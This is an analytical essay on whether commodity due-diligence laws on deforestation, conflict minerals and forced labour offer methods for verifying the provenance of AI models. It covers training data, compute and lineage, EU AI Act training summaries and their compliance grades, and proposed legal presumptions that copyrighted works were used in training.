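# Commodity due-diligence laws as templates for verifying where AI systems come from

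## Three kinds of supply-chain law and the idea of AI provenance

Supply-chain due-diligence laws require companies to find out where their goods came from and how they were made. Some also ban goods from the market if that history is unacceptable or unknown. The best-known laws deal with three harms that a buyer cannot see in the finished product: clearing forest for farmland, financing armed groups through mining, and forced labour. Chocolate tastes the same whether or not its cocoa grew on recently cleared land, so enforcement depends on evidence about the product's history.

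The history of an AI model is just as hard to see from outside. A customer cannot normally tell which texts the developer trained it on, how much computing the training took, or whether the developer started from another company's model. Regulators and rights holders have reasons to want this information. Commodity laws are a natural place to look for methods, because officials and traders have used those methods for years while smugglers tried to evade them. The question is which of them, if any, would work on AI.

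### Cocoa, tantalum and cotton

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2023), usually called the EU Deforestation Regulation or EUDR, lets a company that ships cocoa beans from Ghana to the Netherlands sell them in the EU on three conditions. The land where the beans grew must not have been converted from forest to farmland after 31 December 2020. The growers must have complied with local law on matters such as land rights, labour and tax. The company must have filed a due diligence statement, an electronic declaration that gives the coordinates of the plots. The same rules cover coffee, cattle, oil palm, rubber, soya and wood. In *How the EU Deforestation Policy Could Reduce Forest Loss Around the World*, written for the World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, Zantow (2026) argues that farming is a major driver of tropical forest loss and that European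 demand is a major source of the pressure.

Due diligence here requires the company to collect information on the product, its quantity and the plots it came from, assess the risk that the product breaks the rules, and reduce any risk it finds. The company may sell the product only if the remaining risk is negligible. Other laws arrange the steps differently, but in all of them due diligence is a company's duty to find, assess and reduce specified risks in its supply chain, and to show that it did so.

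This duty falls on the operator, the firm that first places the product on the regulated market and answers for the evidence. Under the EUDR, exporters are also operators. *Regulation (EU) 2025/2650* (2025), an amendment, narrowed the term. A Belgian chocolate maker that buys beans from the importer is now only a "downstream operator", and keeps the reference number of the importer's statement instead of repeating the due diligence. Member states must set the maximum fine for a company at 4% or more of its yearly EU turnover, and the penalties also include confiscation of the goods and the revenue from them. *Fighting deforestation and forest degradation*, an official EU summary, also lists temporary exclusion from public contracts and public funding.

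No company has faced these penalties yet. After several delays, the main duties start on 30 December 2026, or six months later for most of the smallest operators. Mongabay's *Who's implementing EUDR?* (2026), a news series from October, follows cocoa companies in Ghana and soy traders in Brazil that are still adapting to the traceability rules.

Electronics firms use the metal tantalum in capacitors, small components that store charge. Part of the world's supply comes from hand-dug mines in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), where armed groups have taken a cut of the trade. Section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a US financial-reform law of 2010, requires companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock-market regulator, to publish what they did to trace such minerals. According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states whose guidance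 many of these laws follow, the yearly report must include the company's due diligence measures, the country of origin, the facilities that processed the mineral, and the products that are not "DRC conflict free". A phone maker that finds a problem must disclose it but may keep selling its phones.

The EU Conflict Minerals Regulation of 2017 instead puts the duty on firms that import tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold into the Union, and it covers conflict-affected and high-risk areas anywhere in the world. Importers must act on the risks they find, which can include suspending trade with a supplier while they try to fix the problem and ending it if they fail.

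The US Congress passed the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) in 2021 in response to the forced labour of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of Xinjiang in western China. The act builds on a section of the Tariff Act of 1930 that bars goods made "wholly or in part" with forced labour. Because of that wording, customs officers can stop a shirt from Vietnam if some of its yarn began as Xinjiang cotton, or a solar panel if its silicon came from there. The importer has to rebut a legal presumption that the goods were made with forced labour. The EU Forced Labour Regulation of 2024 bans the sale and export of products of forced labour from any country, but it has no such presumption.

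| Law and year of adoption | Example | Harm | Who carries the duty | Sanction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Deforestation Regulation (2023) | Cocoa | Forest loss | Operators | Fines, with a maximum of at least 4% of EU turnover; confiscation |
| Dodd-Frank Act, section 1502 (2010) | Tantalum | Money for armed groups in the DRC and its neighbours | Companies that report to the SEC | No ban on sale; the duty is to disclose |
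| EU Conflict Minerals Regulation (2017) | Tantalum | Money for armed groups in any conflict or high-risk area | EU importers | Each member state sets its own |
| Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (2021) | Cotton, solar silicon | Forced labour connected with Xinjiang | US importers | Exclusion at the border |
| EU Forced Labour Regulation (2024) | Cotton, solar silicon | Forced labour anywhere | Companies that sell in the EU or export from it | Ban on sale and export |

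Laws that address the same harm can take different legal forms. The OECD classes section 1502 as a disclosure law, the EU's minerals regulation as a law on due diligence conduct, and the other three as measures on products and markets. Two laws about the same metal therefore put quite different burdens of proof on companies.

Whatever form the law takes, someone has to connect the finished product to the place where the harm might have happened. They usually do this through the chain of custody, the record of who held a product at each step and whether they kept it apart from other material. This record is fragile. Cotton, for example, may pass through a ginner, a spinner, a weaver and a garment factory, often in different countries, and any of them can mix lots. So regulators look for a choke point, a stage with few firms through which most material must pass. For tantalum that stage is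 smelting, because many small-scale miners sell to a limited number of plants.

### What there is to trace in an AI model

An AI model's provenance is its origin and history, including the data, computing and earlier models that went into it. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) formalizes part of this idea by representing the supply chain as a directed graph, G = (V, E). Each node in V is a dataset or a model, and each arrow in E runs from one node to another derived from it. Node a is a parent of b if an arrow runs from a to b, and an ancestor of b if a path of one or more arrows leads from a to b.

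Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model on web text, and a health company then fine-tunes it (that is, trains it further on narrower material) using hospital records. The parents of the resulting medical model are the general-purpose model and the hospital records. Its ancestors also include the web text, which the health company may never have seen.

People want to trace different parts of this history for different reasons. For training data, the obvious reason is copyright. Authors and publishers want to know whether a developer used their work, and they would struggle to bring a claim without knowing.

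Compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer uses to train or run a model. A government that wants to limit or supervise very large training runs needs a way to know that one has taken place. South Korea's AI Basic Act of 2025, which the OECD includes in its comparison, already requires risk management for systems that meet a specified threshold of computing capacity. Hopkins and colleagues leave compute out of their graph, so anyone who uses the graph to detect very large training runs has to add compute as an input.

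A model's lineage consists of the earlier models it descends from. Hopkins and colleagues describe several ways to derive one model from another. A developer can train an existing model further, merge several models by averaging their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), or train a new model on the outputs of an old one, which is called distillation. A company that spent heavily on a model wants to know whether a competitor has built on an unlicensed copy. Tracing lineage would also help to divide royalties and to assign liability when a flaw in an early model turns up in a later one.

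Tracing a model's ancestry through this graph is hard partly because a developer typically knows the model's parents, sometimes its grandparents, and little beyond that, much as a clothing brand may know its garment factory but not the cotton farms. The components of an AI system are also harder to tell apart in the finished product than those of clothing. Hopkins and colleagues say they mix like "a blended soup", unlike Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour in whatever a child builds. Different training steps can produce models that behave identically, so examining the finished model may not reveal what each ancestor contributed. The supply chain can also be circular, as when a language model writes articles that its developer later collects from the web to train the next version.

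### Applying the laws to AI companies, or borrowing their methods

AI companies buy chips, rent data centres and pay people to label data, so supply-chain laws can already apply to them, as they do to phone makers. Whether the methods in those laws could be used to trace a model's origins is a separate question. A developer could use servers made with conflict-free tantalum, pay every data worker well, and still have trained its model on pirated books.

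Scholarship connecting these laws with AI has mainly been about the mines and the workers. In *Thinking Upstream*, a short position paper, Widder and Wong (2023) compare OpenAI with Nike, which in the 1990s at first disavowed responsibility for conditions in its suppliers' factories. When Kenyan workers were reported to have earned less than $2 an hour filtering traumatic text for ChatGPT, OpenAI replied in part that a subcontractor had managed their pay. Widder and Wong cite the US ban on goods from Xinjiang as evidence that human rights law can reach up a supply chain, and suggest using such law for data workers. They also relay a proposal for "choosy" customers, who would ask an AI supplier whether its data workers earned a proper wage and whether people had consented to the use of their data. The question about consent concerns provenance, but the paper does not work out how a customer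 would check the answer.

Tubaro (2025), in *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence*, treats minerals and data work as parts of one value chain. The paper has two case studies. In the first, Madagascar sends raw materials to Japan and South Korea and supplies data work to France. In the second, Argentina supplies the United States. Tubaro argues that outsourcing shifts the harms of both mineral supply and data work onto poorer countries, while the companies that create the demand avoid responsibility. The analysis is conceptual and draws on published material, so it describes the harms but doesn't measure how common they are.

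The fullest legal treatment is *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain* (Johnston 2025), a student note in the *Stanford Technology Law Review* that examines more than a dozen laws and bills. Its main finding is that coverage is patchy, often for reasons that have little to do with AI. Germany's supply-chain act applies to companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country, so it covers Google and Microsoft but, when Johnston wrote, did not cover OpenAI or Anthropic. Norway's act didn't cover those two either, because they had no permanent establishment there. The 2024 text of the EU's general due diligence directive is broader. It explicitly covers services and applies to foreign companies with more than €450 million in EU turnover, regardless of whether they have staff or offices there. Johnston expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach that threshold soon, and judged from their public documents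 that neither was yet doing what the directive would require.

Johnston also describes an indirect route. The insurer Allianz uses a version of ChatGPT in its daily work. If a court found the tool "necessary" to Allianz's services, OpenAI would become part of the supply chain that Allianz must examine under German law. This would extend the laws a long way, but it depends on the meaning of "necessary", which Johnston leaves to the courts. The statutes also don't make clear which company is responsible for what when companies share equipment. If Microsoft owns a data centre and leases it to OpenAI, Johnston thinks OpenAI should presumably report on labour abuses behind the chips, but finds the wording of the laws too loose to guarantee this.

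Johnston finds that the UFLPA and the Tariff Act apply to "goods", which on a plain reading means physical objects and not AI services. That wording reflects how the acts work, since officers hold a container until someone produces papers. The chips used to train a model pass through customs, even if customers reach the model itself over the internet. The chip industry is also concentrated. Johnston names Nvidia in design, TSMC in manufacturing and ASML in the machines that print the circuits, and notes that such concentration, a "choke point" in the language of the commodity laws, can help to focus regulation.

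Borrowing the methods of these laws means looking for an AI counterpart to each tool. Just as a cocoa importer supplies the coordinates of the plots where its cocoa was grown, a chip owner might have to prove where its chips are. An EU inspector who doubts the papers for a shipment of wood can order a chemical or DNA analysis. Similarly, an investigator might run a statistical test on a model to see whether a certain book was in its training data. The question here is whether these methods can be borrowed, not how miners and data workers are treated.

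The main objection to the comparison is that people can copy data and models at almost no cost but cannot copy ore. A trader who sells a tonne of tantalum ore no longer has it, and a trader who buys one tonne cannot deliver two without getting the second from somewhere else. Many commodity checks rely on this when they add up quantities. Someone who copies a dataset or a set of model weights still has the original, so an inspector will find nothing missing. The objection has less force for compute, because chips are physical goods and an hour of a chip's time can be used only once. For data and models, its force depends on how much each method relies on quantities adding up, so each method has to be tested separately.

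## Who must prove what: disclosure, due diligence and legal presumptions

Companies often cannot find out where their materials came from, so every supply-chain law has to cover cases where the origin is unknown. A law can allow a company to say honestly that it doesn't know, require it to make enough effort to find out, or bar the goods from the market until someone supplies the missing proof. The laws on minerals, deforestation and forced labour differ in their approach, as do the new rules on AI training data.

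### Disclosure: a conflict-minerals filing

Under section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, a company whose products need tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold files a Form SD with the SEC each year. It first makes a "reasonable country of origin inquiry", a good-faith attempt to learn whether the metal came from the DRC or a neighbouring country, or from scrap. The latest form from UFP Industries, a US maker of wood products, lists nine neighbouring countries, including Angola and Zambia.

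In practice, companies make this inquiry by questionnaire. Vistance Networks, which makes network equipment, used a standard template from the Responsible Minerals Initiative, an industry body, for its 2025 products. Manufacturers send the template to their suppliers, who list the smelters they know of and ask their own suppliers the same questions. If the answers give the company reason to think that metal came from the region, it must investigate the metal's source and custody and attach a conflict minerals report. According to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026*, companies still had to make the good-faith inquiry this year, although the SEC has relaxed enforcement of some of the due diligence provisions.

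The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, samples these filings to estimate how often the investigations succeed. GAO (2016) estimated that 67% of the companies that went as far as due diligence could not determine the source of their minerals for 2015. Later GAO reports gave 44% for 2020 and 53% for 2022, and according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals*, 62% reported in 2023 that they could not determine the source. The wording of the measure varied a little, but the figures show no steady improvement. Even fewer companies could determine whether their purchases helped armed groups, which is the question behind the law. In 2015, about 97% of those that did due diligence could not.

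Those answers are lawful because companies are only required to report, as Kavanagh notes in *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*. The law relies on investors and customers to react to what they read.

### Conduct: five steps and a vigilance plan

A duty of conduct goes further than a duty to disclose, because others can judge how well a company carried it out. The OECD's guidance on minerals has five steps: a company sets up systems to trace its suppliers, identifies and assesses the risks, acts on them, arranges independent audits of smelters and refiners, and reports every year.

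France's duty of vigilance law of 2017 applies a similar idea to human rights and the environment. Large companies must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm in their own operations and those of their subsidiaries and regular suppliers. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered La Poste, the postal operator, to redo parts of its plan after a union complained about undocumented workers at its subcontractors. The court found the company's map of risks too general but refused to impose the specific measures the union wanted. A worker who seeks damages under the law must still prove that the company's failure caused the injury.

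Germany's supply-chain act of 2021 also creates a duty of effort. A company must take appropriate steps but need not guarantee that its supply chain is free of abuse, and it must investigate indirect suppliers only if it has concrete indications of a problem there. A German firm that cannot identify the mine behind its tantalum may therefore still comply, provided it can show that it made the effort the law requires.

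### Market access: a load of cocoa

Under the EUDR, an importer in the Netherlands can sell Ghanaian cocoa only if it has coordinates for every plot and the remaining risk is negligible, however much effort it has made. To assess that risk, it considers factors such as forest loss in the area, corruption, and the chance that someone mixed in beans from elsewhere. It may have to commission a survey, for example, before it can file the due diligence statement.

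Suppose a cooperative cannot say which farms filled 40 of its 1,000 sacks. The importer has no coordinates for those 40 and must leave them out. If the cooperative has already mixed the beans, the importer must leave out all 1,000.

The importer still decides for itself whether the remaining risk is negligible, and nobody approves the evidence before the sale. Authorities inspect a sample of operators. The 2023 regulation set yearly inspection targets of 1%, 3% or 9% of operators, depending on the risk rating of the country of production. No enforcement figures exist yet because the main duties have not started.

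### Presumption: a detained shirt

The UFLPA puts the importer in a harder position. It creates a rebuttable presumption, which means that goods are treated as involving forced labour unless the importer proves otherwise. The presumption applies if any part of the goods came from Xinjiang or from a firm on the Entity List, a US government register of companies connected with forced labour. The list had 144 names in February 2026, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Forced Labor Report 2026* (2026). The government added 43 more in August, bringing the total to 187 (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

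If US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) detains a shirt from Vietnam, the importer can argue its case in two ways, which CBP's *Launch of the Forced Labor Portal* names separately. In an "applicability review", the importer tries to show that the presumption does not cover the shirt, using purchase orders, production records and transport papers that connect it to, for example, cotton from Texas. In a request for an exception, the importer accepts the connection with Xinjiang or a listed firm and must show by "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody used forced labour. US courts place that standard above the "more likely than not" of most civil cases and below the "beyond reasonable doubt" of criminal trials.

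Most shipments that CBP detains are not released. In roughly the first three years of enforcement, to July 2025, CBP detained 16,755 shipments worth $3.69 billion, turned away 10,274 of them (about 61%) and let in 5,783, according to a trade association's summary relayed by Certainty Software, which sells compliance tools. In fiscal year 2025, CBP stopped roughly 7,325 shipments and released only about 6.5% of them, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

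According to the newest figures, from the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), CBP detained 17,651 shipments from October 2024 through April 2026 and denied entry to 10,959, or 62%. These counts do not indicate a surge, because in January 2026 CBP revised its public dashboard, which now counts individual import transactions. ArentFox Schiff put the stops for clothing, footwear and textiles alone at 7,618 in fiscal 2025, more than the older total for all industries combined. By value, enforcement fell sharply in 2025, to $187.7 million, according to Reuters.

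The releases also don't show how many importers overcame the presumption. According to Troutman Pepper Locke, CBP's data combine goods that turned out to be outside the law with goods whose importers rebutted the presumption. An importer with good records would much rather prove that its cotton came from Texas than that workers in Xinjiang were working voluntarily.

Suppose an electronics company and a clothing importer both write to every supplier, follow up and learn nothing useful. The electronics company can report this in its Form SD and keep selling, because its duty to the SEC is to give a truthful account of its inquiry. The clothing importer loses its shipment, even if the cotton was produced without forced labor, because under the UFLPA missing evidence counts against the importer. This is harsh on careful importers with bad luck, but it removes the incentive for companies to protect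 themselves by knowing as little as possible.

### Training-data laws on the same scale

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act of 2024, a disclosure rule, requires the provider of any general-purpose AI model (one that can do a wide range of tasks) to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers must use the form in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which gives text sizes in tokens, the words or word fragments that a model processes.

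| Part of the form | What the developer must publish | What it may leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier models | Names of any marketed general-purpose models it modified | Their training data, beyond a link to their summaries |
| Size | A broad range for each type of content; for text, under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | The exact mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Name and link for each one that exceeds 3% of the public data of its type | Names of smaller datasets |
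| Licensed data | Whether it has any, and of what type | The licensors and the works |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones, if publicly known | Names of the rest |
| Scraped websites | Its crawlers, their behaviour and dates; the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Other domains; individual pages and works |
| User data | Whether it used any, and from which services | The data itself |
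| Synthetic data | Names of marketed general-purpose models whose outputs it trained on | Names of unreleased models, if it describes them |
| Processing | Steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | Technical detail |

Smaller companies list the top 5% of domains or the top 1,000, whichever is fewer. The form has no field for compute, but its fields for earlier models and synthetic data provide some information about model lineage, since a developer that distilled a competitor's marketed model has to name that model.

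A novelist might not be able to tell whether a model was trained on her book, even from a summary that fully complies with the EU AI Act. The European Commission considered a list of works to be more than a "summary", which is all the act requires. It recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but this is voluntary. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, checks whether the developer filled in the summary form correctly, but does not investigate whether a particular work was in the training data. It can impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

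Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, if they cannot retrieve some of the information despite their "best efforts", or if retrieving it would be disproportionately burdensome, they may declare the gap and justify it. This is much like a company reporting an unknown source in a conflict-minerals filing.

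California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, also relies on disclosure. Developers of generative AI systems offered to Californians must post a high-level description of their datasets, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of items, whether any are under copyright and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. Developers do not have to list individual works, and the statute sets no penalty of its own.

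The AI Act also imposes a small duty of conduct. Article 53(1)(c) requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from text and data mining. But neither the act nor the Californian statute requires evidence about each source before a model can be sold, as the EUDR does for each plot where cocoa is grown.

### How fully developers have complied

In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) made the first systematic assessment of the European summaries. They broke the form into 242 questions, scored each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, and weighted the scores by importance. One person scored each document and a second checked the result. The transparency scores measured whether the information was clear, complete, consistent and correct, and a separate usefulness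 score measured whether readers could find and understand it.

In January 2026, five months after the duty to publish training-data summaries began for new models, researchers found only four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found nothing from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The best summary, for the Swiss model Apertus, scored 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness. Microsoft's document, for Phi-4, scored 33% and 25%. Microsoft had answered a question about training data by saying that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

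The large developers began publishing summaries as the 2 August 2026 start of enforcement approached. Days after that date, AI Accountability Lab, which conducted the study, had found 39 summaries, as reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). Most earned about a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had listed the domains it crawled, although the form requires this. Many named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which of its dated versions they had used, so a publisher could not check whether its pages were included.

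By early December the AI Accountability Lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that appeared to lack one. Small developers with an interest in openness had the best grades. The French company Pleias, for example, got A+ for both transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 got C and D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro got C+ and C. The AI Office is investigating compliance.

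When grading, the researchers counted optional fields as compulsory to reward fuller answers, so a summary can lose marks without breaking the law. They also read the summaries but not the underlying datasets, so a false summary could earn an A if it was complete and clear. Maynard argues in the blog post *EU AI Act training transparency* that many summaries are missing because of the 2027 deadline for older models, not because of defiance. That may explain some of the absences, but the researchers say they left those older models out of their August count. In other cases, it is unclear whether a summary is required. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol, and whether it must publish a second depends on how Sol was derived, which outsiders do not know.

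### Proposals to presume use

Several lawmakers want something stronger than disclosure. The mildest proposal is the TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in the US Senate in July 2025. A copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used her work could obtain a subpoena for the training records. A court would presume copying only if the developer failed to comply with the subpoena.

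In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on copyright and AI by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). According to the European Parliament's *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, members want the Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption that protected works were used in any generative model whose provider had not fully met its transparency duties. An earlier draft contained an irrebuttable presumption. COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for users' rights, considers the change "more proportionate" in *Parliament adopts INI report on AI and copyright* (2026). If "fully" is taken literally, the presumption would currently apply to most of the leading models, judging by their grades.

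The French bill is the furthest advanced. Senator Laure Darcos introduced it in December 2025, and the Senate passed it unanimously on 8 April 2026. In any civil dispute, a court would presume that the provider of a model or system had used a protected work if a clue related to the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible. Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026) quotes most of the bill's single article. The committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, adopted a compromise amendment on 18 November, as Burnod (2026) reported in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*. The full Assembly was due to debate the bill the next day but ran out of time, so the bill is not law.

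Supporters of the presumption point out that authors have to prove from outside what a developer trained on, while the developer already knows. *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026), by the French law firm Dreyfus, stresses that the bill creates no new property right and only changes the rules of evidence. PROCIREP, the film and television producers' society, wants the presumption mainly as leverage for its members to negotiate licences on fairer terms (*Tribune collective de soutien à la proposition de loi sur l'IA*).

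The presumption also has some basis in probability. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the policy group Open Future, describes it as an "open secret" that developers all rely on essentially the same public data for early training. If so, a newspaper article that has been on the open web for years is probably in the training data of most large models. The inference is weaker for an unpublished manuscript or a page behind a paywall.

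Proof that a developer used a work would not settle the lawsuit, because the developer could still argue that the use was legal. EU law allows text and data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has opted out.

### What a developer could offer in rebuttal

Some rebuttals would be easy. If a developer stopped collecting data in March and an author published a novel that June, dated records should settle the dispute. A developer could also show that its use was lawful by producing a licence. For most other disputes, it would need a searchable inventory of its training data. The British Copyright Council's *Rightsholders gain a significantly stronger litigation position* lists what developers would have to maintain, including full traceability of datasets and "audit-ready evidence" of how they sourced, processed and checked them.

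A log showing that the developer's crawler never visited a publisher's website would not prove that the publisher's articles are absent from the training data, because other people copy articles onto forums and into public datasets. An expert would have to search the training data, which is straightforward for exact copies and harder for translations or close paraphrases.

The hard part of this proof is establishing that the dataset is complete, since the expert can search the dataset for the item without examining the model's parameters. Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, mistakenly places the difficulty in the parameters. In Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), he calls this an impossible negative proof because the developer would have to show that one item was absent from a model with billions of parameters.

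It is easier for a clothing importer than for an AI developer to prove that it did not use a prohibited source. A shirt contains a fixed amount of cotton, so if the papers trace all of it to Texas, none came from Xinjiang. But a developer that proves it licensed a million books could also have used a million pirated ones. It could delete the pirated copies before the expert arrived, and the quantities in the remaining records might still look right.

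Companies that build on other people's models would be worse off under the French bill. Under the EU template, the health company that fine-tuned a general-purpose model only has to name the earlier model and report the hospital records it added. The French bill covers providers of systems as well as models, so an author could sue the health company over web text used to train the earlier model. The company would have no inventory of that text to search and would need the original developer's cooperation, much as a clothing importer needs records from a spinner it has never met.

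Someone also has to check the evidence. CBP has staff who review importers' files, but the AI Office has ruled out work-by-work checks. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which also advises on bills, gave the French proposal a generally favourable opinion in March and suggested that judges could appoint experts. Rudoni asks why a presumption is needed, since a claimant can already request an expert. One answer is that an expert can only examine evidence that still exists, so without the presumption a developer is better off keeping poor records.

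Using experts also weakens the trade-secret objection. The mix of training data is commercially valuable, and the Commission designed its public template with that concern in mind. But a developer can rebut a presumption without publishing the mix. Importers show their suppliers' papers to customs, not to competitors, and French courts can already restrict who sees confidential documents.

Cost is a more serious objection, partly because the trigger is so loose. The bill gives resemblance between a work and a model's output as an example of a sufficient clue, and Rudoni replies that all works of one genre resemble each other. He expects a wave of opportunistic claims. Judges could prevent much of this by demanding a close resemblance. Still, a clothing importer can look up the Entity List before it buys, whereas a developer cannot know in advance which outputs will remind someone of a book.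 The French developer Mistral opposes the bill, as Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026) reports. Other technology companies warn that some models could leave France, although they have named none, according to Boero (2026) in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?*

The top grades of Pleias and Apertus suggest that developers can afford good documentation if they plan for it from the start. The grades are weaker evidence of what it would cost to reconstruct an older model's history. A presumption that applied only to future models would be easier to defend, because every developer could start keeping records before it needed them.

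Even then, the records would come from the company with the most to lose. CBP can check an importer's account against papers from ginners, spinners and shipping lines, but a court's expert would get both the training data and the assurance that it was complete from the developer.

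## Proving where a crop grew

A customs officer cannot tell from a cocoa bean where it grew. The EUDR therefore requires plot coordinates, so that an inspector in Brussels can examine the land in satellite images without relying on the exporter's word. The coordinates do not prove that the beans being sold grew on that plot. A court's expert who searches an AI developer's training data has no equivalent of satellite images for an independent check.

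### From the farm to the EU database

Under the EUDR, an operator must give a plot's location as at least one point of latitude and longitude, with six or more decimal digits. For a plot of more than four hectares, the operator must supply a polygon, a series of points that traces the boundary. For cattle, a single point is enough for a ranch of any size. The European Forest Institute is a research organisation that helps companies prepare for the law. Its factsheet, *Unpacking the geolocation requirements under the EU Deforestation Regulation*, defines a plot as one unbroken piece of land, so a farmer with three separate fields has three plots.

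Six decimal digits are more precise than most people can measure. One degree of latitude is about 111 kilometres, so the sixth decimal digit is about 11 centimetres. According to the European Forest Institute's *Geolocation and the EU Deforestation Regulation* (2025), a smartphone is typically accurate to within 3 to 5 metres, or 10 to 15 metres under dense trees or on steep ground. On a square one-hectare plot, 100 metres on each side, a 15-metre shift would put 15% of the mapped area on the neighbour's land.

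Usually a cooperative or the first buyer collects the coordinates by having someone walk around the farm with a phone or GPS device and record the corners. Each later buyer has to pass the coordinates on with the goods until the operator uploads them to the EU information system, typically as a GeoJSON file (a standard text format for shapes on a map). The system issues a reference number for the due diligence statement, and customs officers and inspectors use that number to look up the plots.

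Mistakes can enter at each handover. For example, six degrees and 30 minutes is 6.5 degrees, so a clerk who types 6.30 records the farm about 22 kilometres from its true location. Some software swaps latitude and longitude. The European Forest Institute also warns of people who record a convenient place, such as the village centre, a road checkpoint or the cooperative's office, instead of the farm.

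If authorities met the European Union's target of inspecting 3% of operators sourcing from standard-risk countries each year by choosing them at random, an operator would have a 74% chance of going ten years without an inspection. Authorities can improve on random selection by targeting suspicious files. The country ratings also help them focus inspections, because countries outside the low-risk group account for 95% of global forest loss, according to the European Commission's *Simplification review on the Regulation (EU) 2023/1115* (2026).

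### Rehearsals with coffee and palm oil

Until the main duties start, voluntary trials are the best evidence of how an inspection would go. The European Forest Institute's *Insights from EUDR preparedness exercise in the coffee sector* (2025) describes a trial with the Belgian and French authorities and one Belgian coffee company. The company used a replica of the EU system to file statements for four shipments, from Uganda, Vietnam, Brazil and Honduras. The inspectors sent two rounds of questions and then met the company in person.

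For palm oil, the European Forest Institute (2026) ran a similar trial with Spain's national authority and two companies that import from Indonesia and Malaysia. In both trials, the organisers looked for volunteers that already had a working due diligence system, and the companies helped choose the shipments. Neither report gives the number of plots with errors. The trials are therefore a good guide to the kinds of problems in a well-prepared company's file, but not to how common those problems are.

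In the coffee files, the inspectors found several faults by looking at the shapes on a map. Some polygons overlapped, so that two farms appeared to cover the same ground. Others had spikes, where one stray point (often the result of a lost satellite signal) pulled the boundary far outside the farm and inflated its area. Some boundaries did not follow edges that were plainly visible in the satellite image. Other polygons were duplicates, including identical shapes in several places, which raises doubt about whether anyone had walked those boundaries.

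The inspectors did not mind small overlaps between hillside farms but were more concerned by large overlaps, which cast doubt on how the company had collected its data. Free software can find most of these faults before an operator files anything.

The palm oil files contained duplicates because one smallholder's farm may supply several mills, and the company had collected coordinates separately for each mill before merging the lists at the refinery. The inspectors could not have known from the file that the duplicates were innocent, and the European Forest Institute recommends giving each plot one identifier across all mills. Some palm oil plots also contained standing forest because the company had submitted the legal boundaries of whole concessions, not just the planted area. The inspectors regarded this as bad data, but not as a breach if no forest had disappeared since 2020.

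The Indonesian shipment raised a harder problem because Indonesian rules restrict the sharing of detailed map data. The company could not submit polygons for plots of more than four hectares, and the inspectors could not meaningfully assess the quality of its location data. The company offered several points per plot instead, but the Spanish authority would not say whether that was acceptable. EU guidance gives no exemption when the country of origin restricts the data, so an importer is left to choose between breaking Indonesian law and breaking European law. The Malaysian shipment did not have this problem because companies in Malaysia may share plot boundaries if they leave out private data about the owners.

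Inspectors also struggled with the volume of paper. The coffee company's description of its system alone ran to hundreds of pages, and the inspectors could not always tell why a document was included. They expected evidence on the day they asked for it, but the company said much of it was still in the producing countries. Still, the participants in the European Forest Institute's coffee trial thought companies could solve all these problems with practice.

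### What a forest map can miss

To check for deforestation, an operator lays its plots over a map of the world's forests at the end of 2020. A plot that had no forest then cannot have been deforested since. If a plot did have forest, the operator checks later satellite images to see whether farmland has replaced it. The European Commission's research centre made a global map for this purpose, with pixels 10 metres across, by combining several satellite datasets.

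The map can show forest where there was none, which puts an honest farmer under suspicion. It can also miss a forest, in which case a farmer can cut the trees down and the plot will still pass as old farmland. The inspectors in the coffee trial said that the map "does not constitute definite proof".

False alarms are a particular danger in agroforestry, where farmers grow coffee or cocoa under taller trees. The EUDR treats this land as a plantation, not forest, but the two can look similar from above. About 90% of Honduran coffee grows this way. Of the 15 Honduran plots in the trial, 10 were missing from the national coffee map. The national land-use maps showed one plot as coffee in 2018 and forest in 2024, while the coffee map for 2020 showed no coffee there. The land-use maps differed because their makers had used different methods, not because a coffee farm had turned into a forest.

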